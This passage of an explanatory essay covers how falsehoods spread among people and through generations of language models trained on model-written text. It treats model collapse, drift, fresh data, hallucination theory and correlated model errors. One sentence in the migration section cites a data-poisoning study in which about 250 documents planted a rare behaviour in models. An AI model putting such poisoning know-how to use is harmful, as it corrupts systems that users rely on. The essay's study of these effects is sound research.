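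Vosoughi and colleagues suggest novelty as an explanation, though they don't claim to have shown that it causes retweets. False stories differed more than true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* reports that false cascades on Twitter also lasted longer, an average of 150 hours compared with 72 for true ones.

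Later work changed the interpretation more than the result. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people and found that almost all the differences in depth, breadth and speed disappeared. Stanford News (2021) gives the example of a true and a false story that each reached 100 people, which nobody could tell apart by how they spread. False stories seem to spread in the same way as true ones but to be more infectious, which selection theory would call greater copying success. One report said this reanalysis refuted the original study, but Lapointe, in *Does False News Travel Faster?*, explained that it confirmed the study.

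The choice of stories is a more serious limitation. Fact-checkers investigate claims that someone doubts, which excludes most true news. Boudry cites the cultural evolution researcher Alberto Acerbi, who argues that the study shows only that rumours later debunked spread better than rumours later confirmed. Vosoughi and colleagues had students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined, and got nearly identical results. That answers the worry about which rumours fact-checkers choose, but the extra sample still consisted of rumours.

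The result also depends on what one counts as a copy. False rumours spread better by retweeting, but a larger proportion of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 separate cascades, each begun by someone who posted the rumour independently. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true rumours were shared more on average. Vosoughi and colleagues consider that study inconclusive because it was smaller and predates the rise of false news after 2013.

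Falsehoods that spread easily can still make up a tiny part of what people post. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* examined 60 million tweets around the French presidential election of 2017 and found 4,888 shares of links on a fact-checkers' list of fake news, or about one per 12,000 tweets, though the list probably missed some. *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* found that misleading articles spread more broadly and deeply than mainstream news but had a smaller total audience.

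Most of these comparisons are between a false story about one subject and a true story about another. The prediction about language models concerns competing answers to the same question, and the French study comes closer to that. People shared each fake story 27.3 times on average and each article debunking one 7.1 times. But a debunking article is an unusual competitor, because it holds little interest for someone who hasn't heard the false claim. The advantage may also be limited to people. In *MOSAIC* (2025), a simulation of a social network whose users were language models, false news did not spread faster than true news.

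### The case that people are hard to fool

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues give a reason to expect limits on how far falsehoods spread. People depend on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. If listening did more harm than good on average, people would stop listening, and speakers would have nothing to gain from talking. Because communication has survived, Sperber and colleagues conclude that people have ways of protecting themselves. They judge whether a speaker is competent and honest, and whether a claim fits what they already know.

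Mercier, who co-wrote that paper and the bloodletting study, extended the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people check claims most carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them, and that many of the false beliefs they profess have little effect on what they do. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was holding abused children. Some believers left it one-star reviews, a mild response for people who thought children were being held there, but one man went there with a rifle. Many people who share such stories may not believe them, and may share them for entertainment or to show which political side they are on.

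This account fits much of the evidence. The Duke students valued plausibility, and people who retweet a false rumour suffer almost no consequences. Medicine fits less well, because sick people have good reason to be careful. One reply is that checking a claim against existing beliefs helps only if those beliefs are right. Miton contrasts bloodletting, which people found intuitive, with vaccination, which works but which many people find counterintuitive. Careful people with the wrong intuitions would accept bloodletting and refuse vaccination.

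Another reply is that careful people may see distorted evidence. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with a clinical trial of the diet. After about six months, 93 percent of the reviewers who gave figures reported losing at least 10 kilograms, but only 27 percent of trial participants had lost that much. The gap appeared in every period from 1996 to 2012, so a burst of fake reviews is an unlikely explanation. People who succeed are probably more inclined to write reviews. In further experiments, participants used the evidence sensibly, but they were more likely to choose a diet if they saw typical reviews, which left out many failures, than if they saw reviews edited to match the clinical results.

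Corrections help somewhat, although many people never see them. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) studied election rumours and found far more posts about false or misleading narratives than posts linking to fact-checks of them, even for narratives that fact-checkers had covered. Corrections attached to the post itself seem to work better. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) reports that misleading posts spread less when users' corrections are attached to them.

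Idle beliefs may do a society little harm, but people who repeat them for fun still add copies to the body of text.

### Appeal, cost and feedback

Strong appeal helped bloodletting, urban legends and false news spread, but the useless remedies in Tanaka and colleagues' model spread without it. Someone who repeats a false legend about a rat loses nothing, but false ideas can also spread when they are harmful, as bloodletting did even though it could damage patients' health. The risk of harm gives people a reason to check an idea, but that is of little use if they can't connect the harm with its cause.

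In all these cases, people get only weak feedback from the world about whether an idea is true. A patient doesn't know what would have happened without the treatment, a listener can't question the friend of a friend, and a Twitter user can retweet a story long before anyone investigates it.

Tanaka and colleagues note that their model also applies to ways of finding and preparing food, with hunger in place of illness. Hunger returns every day, nobody recovers from it without eating, and onlookers can see what a method yields. In the model, these conditions favour methods that work. They suggest this is why alternative ways of processing food cause much less controversy than alternative medicine.

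## What is lost when a model learns from sampled text

Bloodletting and false news spread because people found them appealing or couldn't tell they were wrong. A language model can lose a true statement without either cause, because it learns from a finite sample of text, which always leaves something out.

### One round of the loop

In each round of the loop, a developer fits a model to one text, and the model writes another for its successor. Suppose the fitting is perfect, so that a statement with a share *p* of the original text has, on average, the same share of what the model writes. If the model writes M statements, the chance that this one is missing from all of them is

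(1 − p)^M ≈ e^(−k)

where k = p × M is the expected number of mentions. With one expected mention, the statement is missing 37 percent of the time. With three, the figure is 5 percent.

A statement that survives enters the next round with however many copies it happened to get, so the losses add up. If every text is large and the same size as the last, the chances are:

| Copies in the first text | Missing after one round | Missing after ten rounds |
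|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 30 | almost never | 0.6% |

In this idealised loop, a statement that disappears never returns, because a model that gives it no probability can't write it. A claim that was posted only once has an 84 percent chance of disappearing within ten rounds, whether it is true or false.

### Drift between true and false answers

In the Wright-Fisher model, a standard model of drift in population genetics, each generation is a random sample of the one before. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) connected this model with the loss of rare words from language models' text. Riis proves the match is exact when a language model learns only word frequencies and its output replaces the whole corpus.

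A variant's share stays the same on average from one round to the next, but chance moves it up or down each time. A variant that reaches zero can't return, so eventually only one is left, with a share of 1. For the average to stay the same, a variant that started at 0.3 must be the one left in 30 percent of cases. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove for a simple model that predicts the next token that a token's chance of being the only one left equals its starting share.

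Being false therefore gives a statement no advantage. If 70 percent of statements name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 30 percent name Sydney, Canberra ends up as the only answer left 70 percent of the time. If the wrong 30 percent is instead split equally among ten cities, Canberra's chance of being the only answer left is still 70 percent, but each wrong city's chance is only 3 percent.

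Drift changes the number of questions on which falsehood dominates. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each with the same number of statements, 70 percent of them true and 30 percent false. The true answer leads on every question at first. Drift eventually leaves only one answer to each question, and on about 300 questions that answer is false, although false statements still make up about 30 percent of the text. If a common misconception starts with the 70 percent instead, drift reduces the number of questions on which falsehood dominates, leaving only the true answer on about 300 of them.

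Drift removes variety slowly unless there are few statements on a question. Geneticists measure variety as the chance that two randomly drawn copies differ. By the same measure, each generation multiplies the variety among n statements by 1 − 1/n on average. Half of it is gone after about seven generations with ten statements, but only after 693 with a thousand. Seddik and colleagues prove that the average time until one answer remains grows at least in proportion to n and at most in proportion to n², and their simulations suggest that it is close to the lower limit. Drift alone is therefore mainly a danger to obscure subjects, which have few statements about them.

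Chance can also eliminate a false answer before its copying advantage makes much difference. The earlier calculation, in which a false answer with a 10 percent copying advantage rose from 1 percent to a majority in 49 generations, left out chance. If such an answer starts as a single copy in a large body of text, and the number of copies each instance leaves varies as it does in random sampling, the answer dies out 82 percent of the time. If it starts with ten copies, it dies out 14 percent of the time.

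### The first experiments, and what counts as collapse

The usual starting point is a 2024 *Nature* article by Shumailov and colleagues, who distinguish early model collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. They consider sampling error the main cause, and the limits of the models and training procedures secondary causes.

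Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write 64 more tokens after each block, and trained the next model on the generated text.

The study measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the original text lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity then rose by 20 to 28 points in lineages that kept none of the original text, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of it.

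The experiment does not isolate drift. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random, and so favours common forms over rare ones. The prompts came from the original articles, which gave the models some real text to work from. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Sampling loss can't explain this new text, because sampling only removes existing forms.

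In their first setting, Shumailov and colleagues also discarded text that a developer would probably keep. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues examined the alternative, in which each generation adds synthetic text to all the earlier text. According to Vu, Reeves and Wenger's *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (2026), this and similar studies found that the error of later models stays below a fixed limit. The original text stays in the pool, and each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total.

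Vu and colleagues also cite later work by Apratim Dey and David Donoho that extends the limit to a wide range of models. That limit is π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error of a model that learned from the original data alone. This factor is the sum of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., whose terms shrink as the pool grows. Keeping old text also preserves its mistakes, so accumulation protects a corpus from drift but doesn't make it more accurate.

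Researchers disagree about whether such results count as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. Some authors mean any rise in average error, others a rise without limit, and others the loss of rare data. Two groups even disagreed about the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's group disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

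Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many prominent studies delete all earlier data after each round, which they consider unrealistic. The title of their paper's 2026 version includes the phrase "unrealistic assumptions". Schaeffer co-wrote the accumulation study, so he is not a neutral judge, but the objection is fair because developers do reuse old data. The critics accept that losing rare data is a real threat. Only one of their eight definitions, the appearance of data that the original distribution doesn't support, comes close to describing falsehood, but a sentence that nobody has written before may still be true.

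Sampling can create a falsehood when the content is a number. Shumailov and colleagues analyse a model that fits a bell curve to data, draws new values from the curve, fits another curve to those values, and so on. The spread eventually shrinks to zero, while the expected squared distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute that growth to random drift in the average.

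Suppose that documents give estimates of a city's population with an average of 500,000 and a standard deviation of 50,000. If a model trained on them writes 100 new estimates, their average will typically be off by about 5,000, and each later round of training and sampling adds another error. Later models could eventually repeat a single wrong number that no person ever wrote. But that number is as likely to be too high as too low, and ease of copying is not why the models repeat it.

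### What drift predicts in a world that stays the same

Le tested whether drift alone could predict what a lineage loses. The main experiments used trigram models, which predict each word mostly from the two before it. The first model in each lineage learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Twelve more generations followed, each trained on a text of the same size.

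Le then counted how many words outside the book's 1,000 most common appeared in each training text, relative to the first. To predict this rare-word coverage, Le replaced the model with random draws from the previous text's word counts. The prediction had no parameter to adjust. These are the results for Darwin after twelve generations:

| Fresh text in each generation | Coverage observed | Coverage predicted by drift | Coverage from the fresh text alone |
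|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The results for Melville were similar, and the largest error at any generation for either book was 0.028. The last column shows how much copying preserves. With 10 percent fresh text, the fresh part alone contains 15 percent as many rare words as the first text, but the lineage reaches 49 percent because words that arrived earlier survive for a while. Lineages that kept all past text lost no rare words, though their perplexity on held-out text rose by 30 to 40 percent.

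Without fresh text, the Darwin lineage's perplexity rose to 7.7 times its starting value. A sample from the last generation is too incoherent to be a false claim about hybrids: "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

Le repeated the experiment with OPT-125m on Wikipedia text. Each generation started from the original pretrained model, and the models generated text without prompts or beam search. With no fresh text, the lineage kept 75 percent of its rare words after the first round, slightly below the 78 percent expected from drift. After ten generations it kept 59 percent, well above the expected 33 percent. With 30 percent fresh text, it kept 81 percent, within one percentage point of the expected value.

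Le suggests that the pretrained model acts as a reserve, because it learned many of these rare words before the experiment began and each generation starts from it again. To check this, Le compared lineages that restarted from the pretrained model with lineages in which each model continued from its predecessor. Both learned from research abstracts written after OPT's original training, with 30 percent fresh text. In late generations, the restarting models gave rare words about 62 percent of the probability that models trained only on fresh text gave them, and this figure had levelled off. For the continuing models, the figure was about 44 percent and still falling.

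In another experiment, Le tested knowledge of facts by inventing 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. In one version, nobody ever moved. With 30 percent fresh text, lineages that restarted from the pretrained model named the right city for 19 percent of people, and models trained only on fresh text reached 55 percent. Continuing from the previous model instead of restarting raised accuracy from 19 to 65 percent, the reverse of what happened with the abstracts. This is probably because the pretrained model had already learned many rare words but nothing about the invented people, so restarting from it could not restore lost facts about them.

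Le scored the city to which each model assigned the highest probability. A model that had lost a fact therefore usually gave a wrong answer, even if no false statement about that person had spread through the training text. When people move, models also give outdated answers, which is a separate problem.

### Fresh data as migration

An isolated population can recover a lost gene variant if a migrant brings it back, and fresh data can do the same for a lineage of models. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, calculates how much is needed if a learner simply copies the frequencies in its training sample. With *m* real samples in each generation and many more inherited ones, variety settles at about

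2m / (2m + 1)

of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of the variety and ten preserve 95 percent, however large the rest of the training set is. The count of real samples matters, not their share. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb, which recommends one migrant per generation.

This measure of variety depends mostly on common items, so it can stay high even when rare items are lost. In Le's Darwin lineages, 10 percent fresh text meant about 3,000 words per generation. By Gilestro's full formula, that amount should preserve 99.98 percent of the original variety, but coverage of rare words fell by half.

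Gilestro uses the same arithmetic as for loss to calculate how likely real data is to include a single rare item. If one real sample in 10,000 mentions a fact, 10,000 real samples per generation give it only a 63 percent chance of appearing. Raising the chance to 95 percent takes 30,000 samples. The samples also have to cover the right subject. In a simulation with ten topics, real data about one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount of data spread over all ten preserved 7 percent.

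Other researchers recommend more real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough, and argues that more is needed than earlier work implied. Seddik and colleagues conclude that a training set should contain considerably less synthetic data than original data. Some of the disagreement comes from different goals. Gilestro finds a smooth curve rather than a point at which a lineage switches from collapsing to safe, so a threshold in that model depends on how much loss someone is willing to accept.

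Measuring only how often a category appears can also hide a loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on pictures of clothing and accessories for six rounds, adding random noise to some of the synthetic data before each round. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share, because the noise made other items resemble bags and made real bags less typical. Similarly, a corpus could keep the same amount of text about a disease while losing the specific facts a doctor would look for.

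Migration brings in false claims just as it brings in true ones. Gilestro cites a study of deliberate data poisoning in which about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on twenty times more data. A false claim that appears in a similar number of documents in every generation could persist just as a true one would.

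With drift and migration alone, the expected share of false statements moves towards their share in the fresh text. If fresh text makes up 10 percent of each training set, the gap between the two shares shrinks by a tenth every generation and halves in about seven. A lineage that starts more accurate than its fresh text will therefore tend to become less accurate.

### Models that learn from one another

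The web contains text from many models, so a fact that one model has lost may survive in another. If each of three models has an even chance of keeping a rare fact, and their losses are independent, the chance that at least one keeps it is 87.5 percent. The chance is lower if the models tend to lose the same facts. With a correlation of 0.8 between them, a formula in Gilestro's paper gives 57.5 percent. If every model has lost the fact, they can't recover it from one another.

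A surviving fact also has to reach the next model. Suppose the next model trains on an equal mixture of text from several others, only one of which retains a very rare fact. Adding more models makes it more likely that at least one retains the fact, but also shrinks each model's share of the mixture. Gilestro proves that these two effects cancel for very rare items, so the fact is no more likely to survive than if the next model had learned from one of the others chosen at random. To improve the odds, someone would have to identify the model that retains the fact and give its text more weight.

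Vu and colleagues tested this kind of exchange with pairs and trios of small language models. In one experiment, two copies of a Llama model with a billion parameters started with the same collection of books. One also had science questions and the other had school mathematics problems. Over 15 generations, the models trained on their original data, on text that the two of them had written, or on an equal mixture. The table shows each model's prediction error, where lower is better:

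| | At the start | Original data only | Half model-written | All model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When trained on the equal mixture, each model improved at the other's subject and lost little or nothing at its own. When trained only on model-written text, the mathematics model became much worse at mathematics. The models produced this text by completing prompts from their own private data, so some of the benefit may have come from the real questions in those prompts rather than from what the models had learned.

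The models' answers to science questions also became more alike. Their similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.73 to 0.88 with the equal mixture, but fell to 0.70 when the models trained only on their original data. Models that resemble each other probably lose the same facts, which makes them less useful as backups. They may also make the same mistakes, and if a later model learned from several of them, its training data would repeat a shared mistake as if several sources had confirmed it.

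Who learns from whom matters too. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent the models as a network, with an arrow from each source of text to each model that learns from it. Real data counts as a stable source, and so does any model that has stopped updating. They say that a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. They prove that this happens in two cases:

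- No stable source reaches the model, directly or through other models.
- The model learns, directly or indirectly, from another model that no stable source reaches.

All other models in the network avoid collapse. The proof covers linear regression and, for large samples, a broader class of statistical models. It assumes that every arrow carries at least some fixed share of the learner's data.

In the second case, a model can have plenty of real data and still collapse, which is surprising after the results on migration. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, three models learn only from each other, and a fourth learns from real data and from one of the three. The fourth collapses along with the rest, even if real data makes up most of its training set. In another example, several student models learn from a teacher model that never updates. If the teacher starts to learn from even one student,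 every model collapses.

If every developer trains partly on human writing, the first case never arises, so the second doesn't either. But a stable source can still be inaccurate. A model that has stopped updating counts as stable because its errors no longer grow, but student models can still learn the errors it already has.

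## How learners add errors and pull text towards their own biases

Sampling can make a false answer more common, but it rarely creates one, except with numbers. New false statements come mainly from the learner, which has to assign probabilities to things its training text doesn't settle.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider a model whose training text contains no errors. They separate arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, from systematic ones. Anyone who knows arithmetic can work out the systematic fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523. A learner can't work out an arbitrary fact it has never seen, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday.

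Their argument assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the probability it gives to statements matches how often such statements occur in real text. Ordinary next-token training pushes models towards calibration. The argument also uses an estimate, dating back to Alan Turing, that the chance the next item will be new is roughly the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample.

Suppose a training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. The next birthday statement from the same source has about a 20 percent chance of being about someone new. A calibrated model therefore has to assign about 20 percent of its probability to statements about people whose birthdays it has never seen. For each of these people, 364 of the 365 dates are wrong and the text gives no evidence of which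 is right, so nearly all of that 20 percent goes to false statements.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of training statements about people who appear only once, E the number of wrong answers to each question, N the number of training statements and δ a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, with *s* at 20 percent and perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 8 percent for a million statements and 18 percent for 100 million. The simpler rule, that the error rate is at least *s*, is an approximation for very large samples.

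The proof uses a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a high probability and as an error if the model gives it a low one. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on this test. *Innovation* (2026) adds that a calibrated model must produce new statements if its training text lacks even one fact, and that a fixed fraction of those statements will very probably be false.

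These errors are avoidable in principle. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes none, and post-training can move a model away from calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors survive post-training because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". There is also no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that its training text repeats. Kalai and Vempala give published references as an example and suggest that invented references have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

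Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. If each of these dates entered the next training text as a single copy, each would have an 84 percent chance of disappearing within ten rounds of sampling, and newly invented dates would replace those that disappeared. This process can keep many statements about obscure people false without making any particular falsehood common, and it doesn't depend on how easily a falsehood is copied.

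### Mistakes that coincide

True answers have an advantage if people who check a fact tend to agree while their mistakes differ. But language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

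A 60 percent agreement rate would result if about three-quarters of all wrong answers went to one false option and the other two false options split the rest equally. The most popular false answer would then be more common than the true one whenever fewer than 43 percent of answers were right. If wrong answers were spread evenly, accuracy would have to fall below 25 percent before any false answer became more common than the true one.

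Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after accounting for models from the same company. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but concentrate them on the same falsehoods. This may be because accurate models fail mostly on questions where a wrong option looks especially plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by using other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would coincide anyway. The adjustment helps show whether two models are unusually alike, but it matters less for the text used to train the next model, which will contain the same falsehood several times whatever the reason.

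Recent studies found even more overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Test writers choose tempting wrong options, so multiple-choice results probably overstate the overlap in ordinary text. Forecasts don't have this problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

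A falsehood that ten models produce independently can look as if it has spread by copying. Henrich, Boyd and Richerson warned against inferring copying success from popularity. But agreement between models doesn't prove that they produced the falsehood independently either, since they may all have learned the same human misconception. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. Testing models whose training text ends before a false claim first appeared could help separate the explanations. If those models also produce the claim, copying isn't needed to explain it.

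### Errors in both directions

Learners can also turn false statements into true ones. Suppose that in each generation a true statement turns false with probability *a* and a false one turns true with probability *b*, and that every statement leaves the same number of copies. If *f* is the share of false statements, the share in the next generation is

f′ = f × (1 − b) + (1 − f) × a

The share stops changing when as many statements turn false as turn true, which happens at

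f = a / (a + b)

Each generation multiplies the distance from this value by 1 − a − b, so the effect of the starting point fades.

| Chance of turning false (*a*) | Chance of turning true (*b*) | False share after 10 generations, from all true | False share after 10 generations, from all false | Long-run false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 18% | 91% | 67% |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 9% | 20% | 10% |

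In the first row, at least 98 percent of copies are faithful, but two-thirds of statements are eventually false. If the text starts out entirely true, false statements become the majority in generation 46. The false answer with a 10 percent copying advantage took about as long, rising from 1 percent to a majority in 49 generations. As in Nettle's simulations, the cause couldn't be identified from the trend alone.

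True statements turn false equally often in both rows, but the outcomes differ because false statements turn true 18 times as often in the second row. Predicting how much falsehood will build up over many generations therefore requires both the rate at which models make things up and the rate at which they replace false statements with true ones. The theory of hallucination does not determine the replacement rate.

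The number of possible wrong answers also matters. If a question has ten possible answers and each copying error lands on one of the other nine at random, then *b* is one-ninth of *a*, and 90 percent of statements end up false. These are spread evenly across the nine false answers, so each ends up with 10 percent of all statements, the same share as the true answer. A particular falsehood can prevail through copying errors only if they lead towards it more often than away from it.

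### Where a chain of learners ends up

Mathematicians can say exactly where such a chain will settle if its learners follow Bayes' rule. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied these learners in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. Each learner starts with a prior, P(h), the probability it gives to a hypothesis *h* before seeing any data. It receives data *d* from the previous learner and calculates a new probability, P(h | d), in proportion to P(d | h) × P(h). It then picks a hypothesis at random according to these new probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

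Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of a learner holding hypothesis *h* eventually becomes P(h), whatever the first learner believed. To see why, suppose that a learner already holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. It then produces data with exactly the probabilities P(d) that the next learner expects, and the next learner's beliefs average out to

Σ P(d) × P(h | d) = P(h)

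where the sum runs over all possible data. The prior reproduces itself, and other starting points move towards it. As Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, put it, learners end up being taught nothing they didn't already know.

The two-state chain is a special case. Suppose learners give a false answer a prior of two-thirds and the true answer one-third. Each sees a single statement, which matches the previous learner's belief 90 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives a 26 percent chance that a true belief turns false and a 13 percent chance of the reverse, so the false share settles at two-thirds, the same as the prior. If each learner saw more statements, both chances would fall but their ratio would stay at two to one, so the false share would approach the same level more slowly.

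The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- All learners have the same prior and interpret data in the same way.
- Each learns only from its predecessor, and no observations of the world enter the chain.
- Learners choose a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability.
- The chain can move from any hypothesis to any other, if not always in one step.

The result depends on the third assumption. If learners in the example always chose the more probable hypothesis, they would believe the statement they saw, and the false share would settle at half. If statements also matched the previous learner's belief only 60 percent of the time, the prior would outweigh the evidence and all learners would hold the false belief. A low temperature may push language models in this direction, because it favours the most probable continuation. The second assumption matters even more for the prediction,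 because if learners also observe the world, the outcome depends on the world as well as on the prior.

In *Iterated Learning* (2007), Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky tested the theorem with chains of people, each learning the relationship between two quantities from the previous person's examples. According to Guo and colleagues, the chains arrived at a straight rising line within one to four generations, whatever relationship they started with. People seem to expect one quantity to rise with another, and the chains came to reflect that expectation even when the original data contradicted it.

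In 2024, Ren and colleagues applied the theorem to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing the values it learned in training. As Guo and colleagues describe the result, if this kind of learning approximates Bayes' rule, repeated self-training steadily strengthens the model's prior biases. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) also credits the work with showing that subtle biases grow through repetition. Such growth is consistent with convergence on the prior, in which text that starts out less biased than the model becomes more biased until it matches the model's prior, and then stops changing.

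Ordinary training, which does adjust the model's weights, might not follow Bayes' rule. Guo and colleagues call the link to iterated learning a structural correspondence rather than a mathematical equivalence. Even if the theorem holds for a language model, it predicts more false answers only where the model's prior favours them. Whether the prior favours them depends on how training treats true and false statements.

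### Attractors and selection

Dan Sperber had reached a similar conclusion about human culture in *Explaining Culture* (1996). He argued that people rarely copy an idea. They observe what someone says or does, infer the idea behind it, and fill in the rest with what they already find natural, so their versions move towards forms he called attractors. Selection theory explains a common idea by how many copies it leaves, while attraction theory explains it by how learners rebuild what they receive.

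Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, compares biased copying to a faulty photocopier that makes each copy slightly darker than the original. If someone keeps copying the copies, the page eventually turns black. From then on every copy is perfect, and a visitor might think the machine works well. Similarly, faithful copying of a common idea doesn't show that learners copy well in general, because the idea may be the one form that their biases leave unchanged.

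Morin adds that only distortions in a consistent direction create an attractor, and that the same habit can preserve a text or damage it. Medieval scribes introduced many errors while trying to correct what they took to be mistakes, but they restored the original when they were right. A language model that "corrects" an unusual statement towards a familiar one could also restore the original or introduce a new error. In the two-state chain, this habit would contribute to both *a* and *b*.

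Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, accept for the sake of argument that attractors are strong, but maintain that selection still matters. In their first model, people's beliefs about the Moon range from 0 (it is a conscious being) to 1 (it is a big rock). Mixed beliefs are hard to hold, so learners shift their inferences towards the nearer extreme. Learners are also slightly more likely to copy people whose beliefs are closer to 1.

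In one simulation, 200 people held beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1. Each time they learned from someone, their inference moved halfway to the nearer end of the scale, and a person at 1 was only 5 percent more likely to be copied than a person at 0. Beliefs quickly gathered at the two ends, which acted as attractors. After that, the attractors had no further effect on the balance between the two groups, and the weak preference for copying people at 1 moved the population towards 1, though chance made individual runs uneven. When there are several strong attractors, selection can therefore determine which one the population moves towards.

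This conclusion depends on learners ending up near the same extreme, 0 or 1, as the person they learn from, which they always do in the model. In the two-state chain, learners sometimes turn true statements into false ones, or false into true. If the chances of these changes are 0.02 and 0.01, false statements settle at 67 percent when both kinds leave equally many copies. If true statements leave 10 percent more copies, the false share drops to about 20 percent. But if learners alter statements ten times as often, with chances of 0.2 and 0.1, the same advantage lowers the false share only to 61 percent. Henrich and Boyd are therefore right about attractors that learners seldom leave, but not about rapid alteration in one direction, where Sperber is right.

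Morin disagrees with Henrich and Boyd's view that selective copying outweighs transformation, and thinks the balance has to be estimated case by case. He also concedes that the two can be hard to tell apart. His study of portraits found that painters increasingly showed their subjects looking straight at the viewer. Painters may have copied the most successful portraits, which is selection, or copied their elders' style and made the gaze more direct, which is attraction. Which explanation fits depends partly on whether one counts portraits or painters.

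A second model by Henrich and Boyd shows that conformity can correct most copying errors. Each learner observes ten people, misreads each one's belief 20 percent of the time, and adopts the belief that seems most common. If everyone holds the same belief, only about 2 percent of learners get it wrong. Language models' mistakes don't cancel out as well. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went to a mistake that many models shared.

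### Ten generations of two language models

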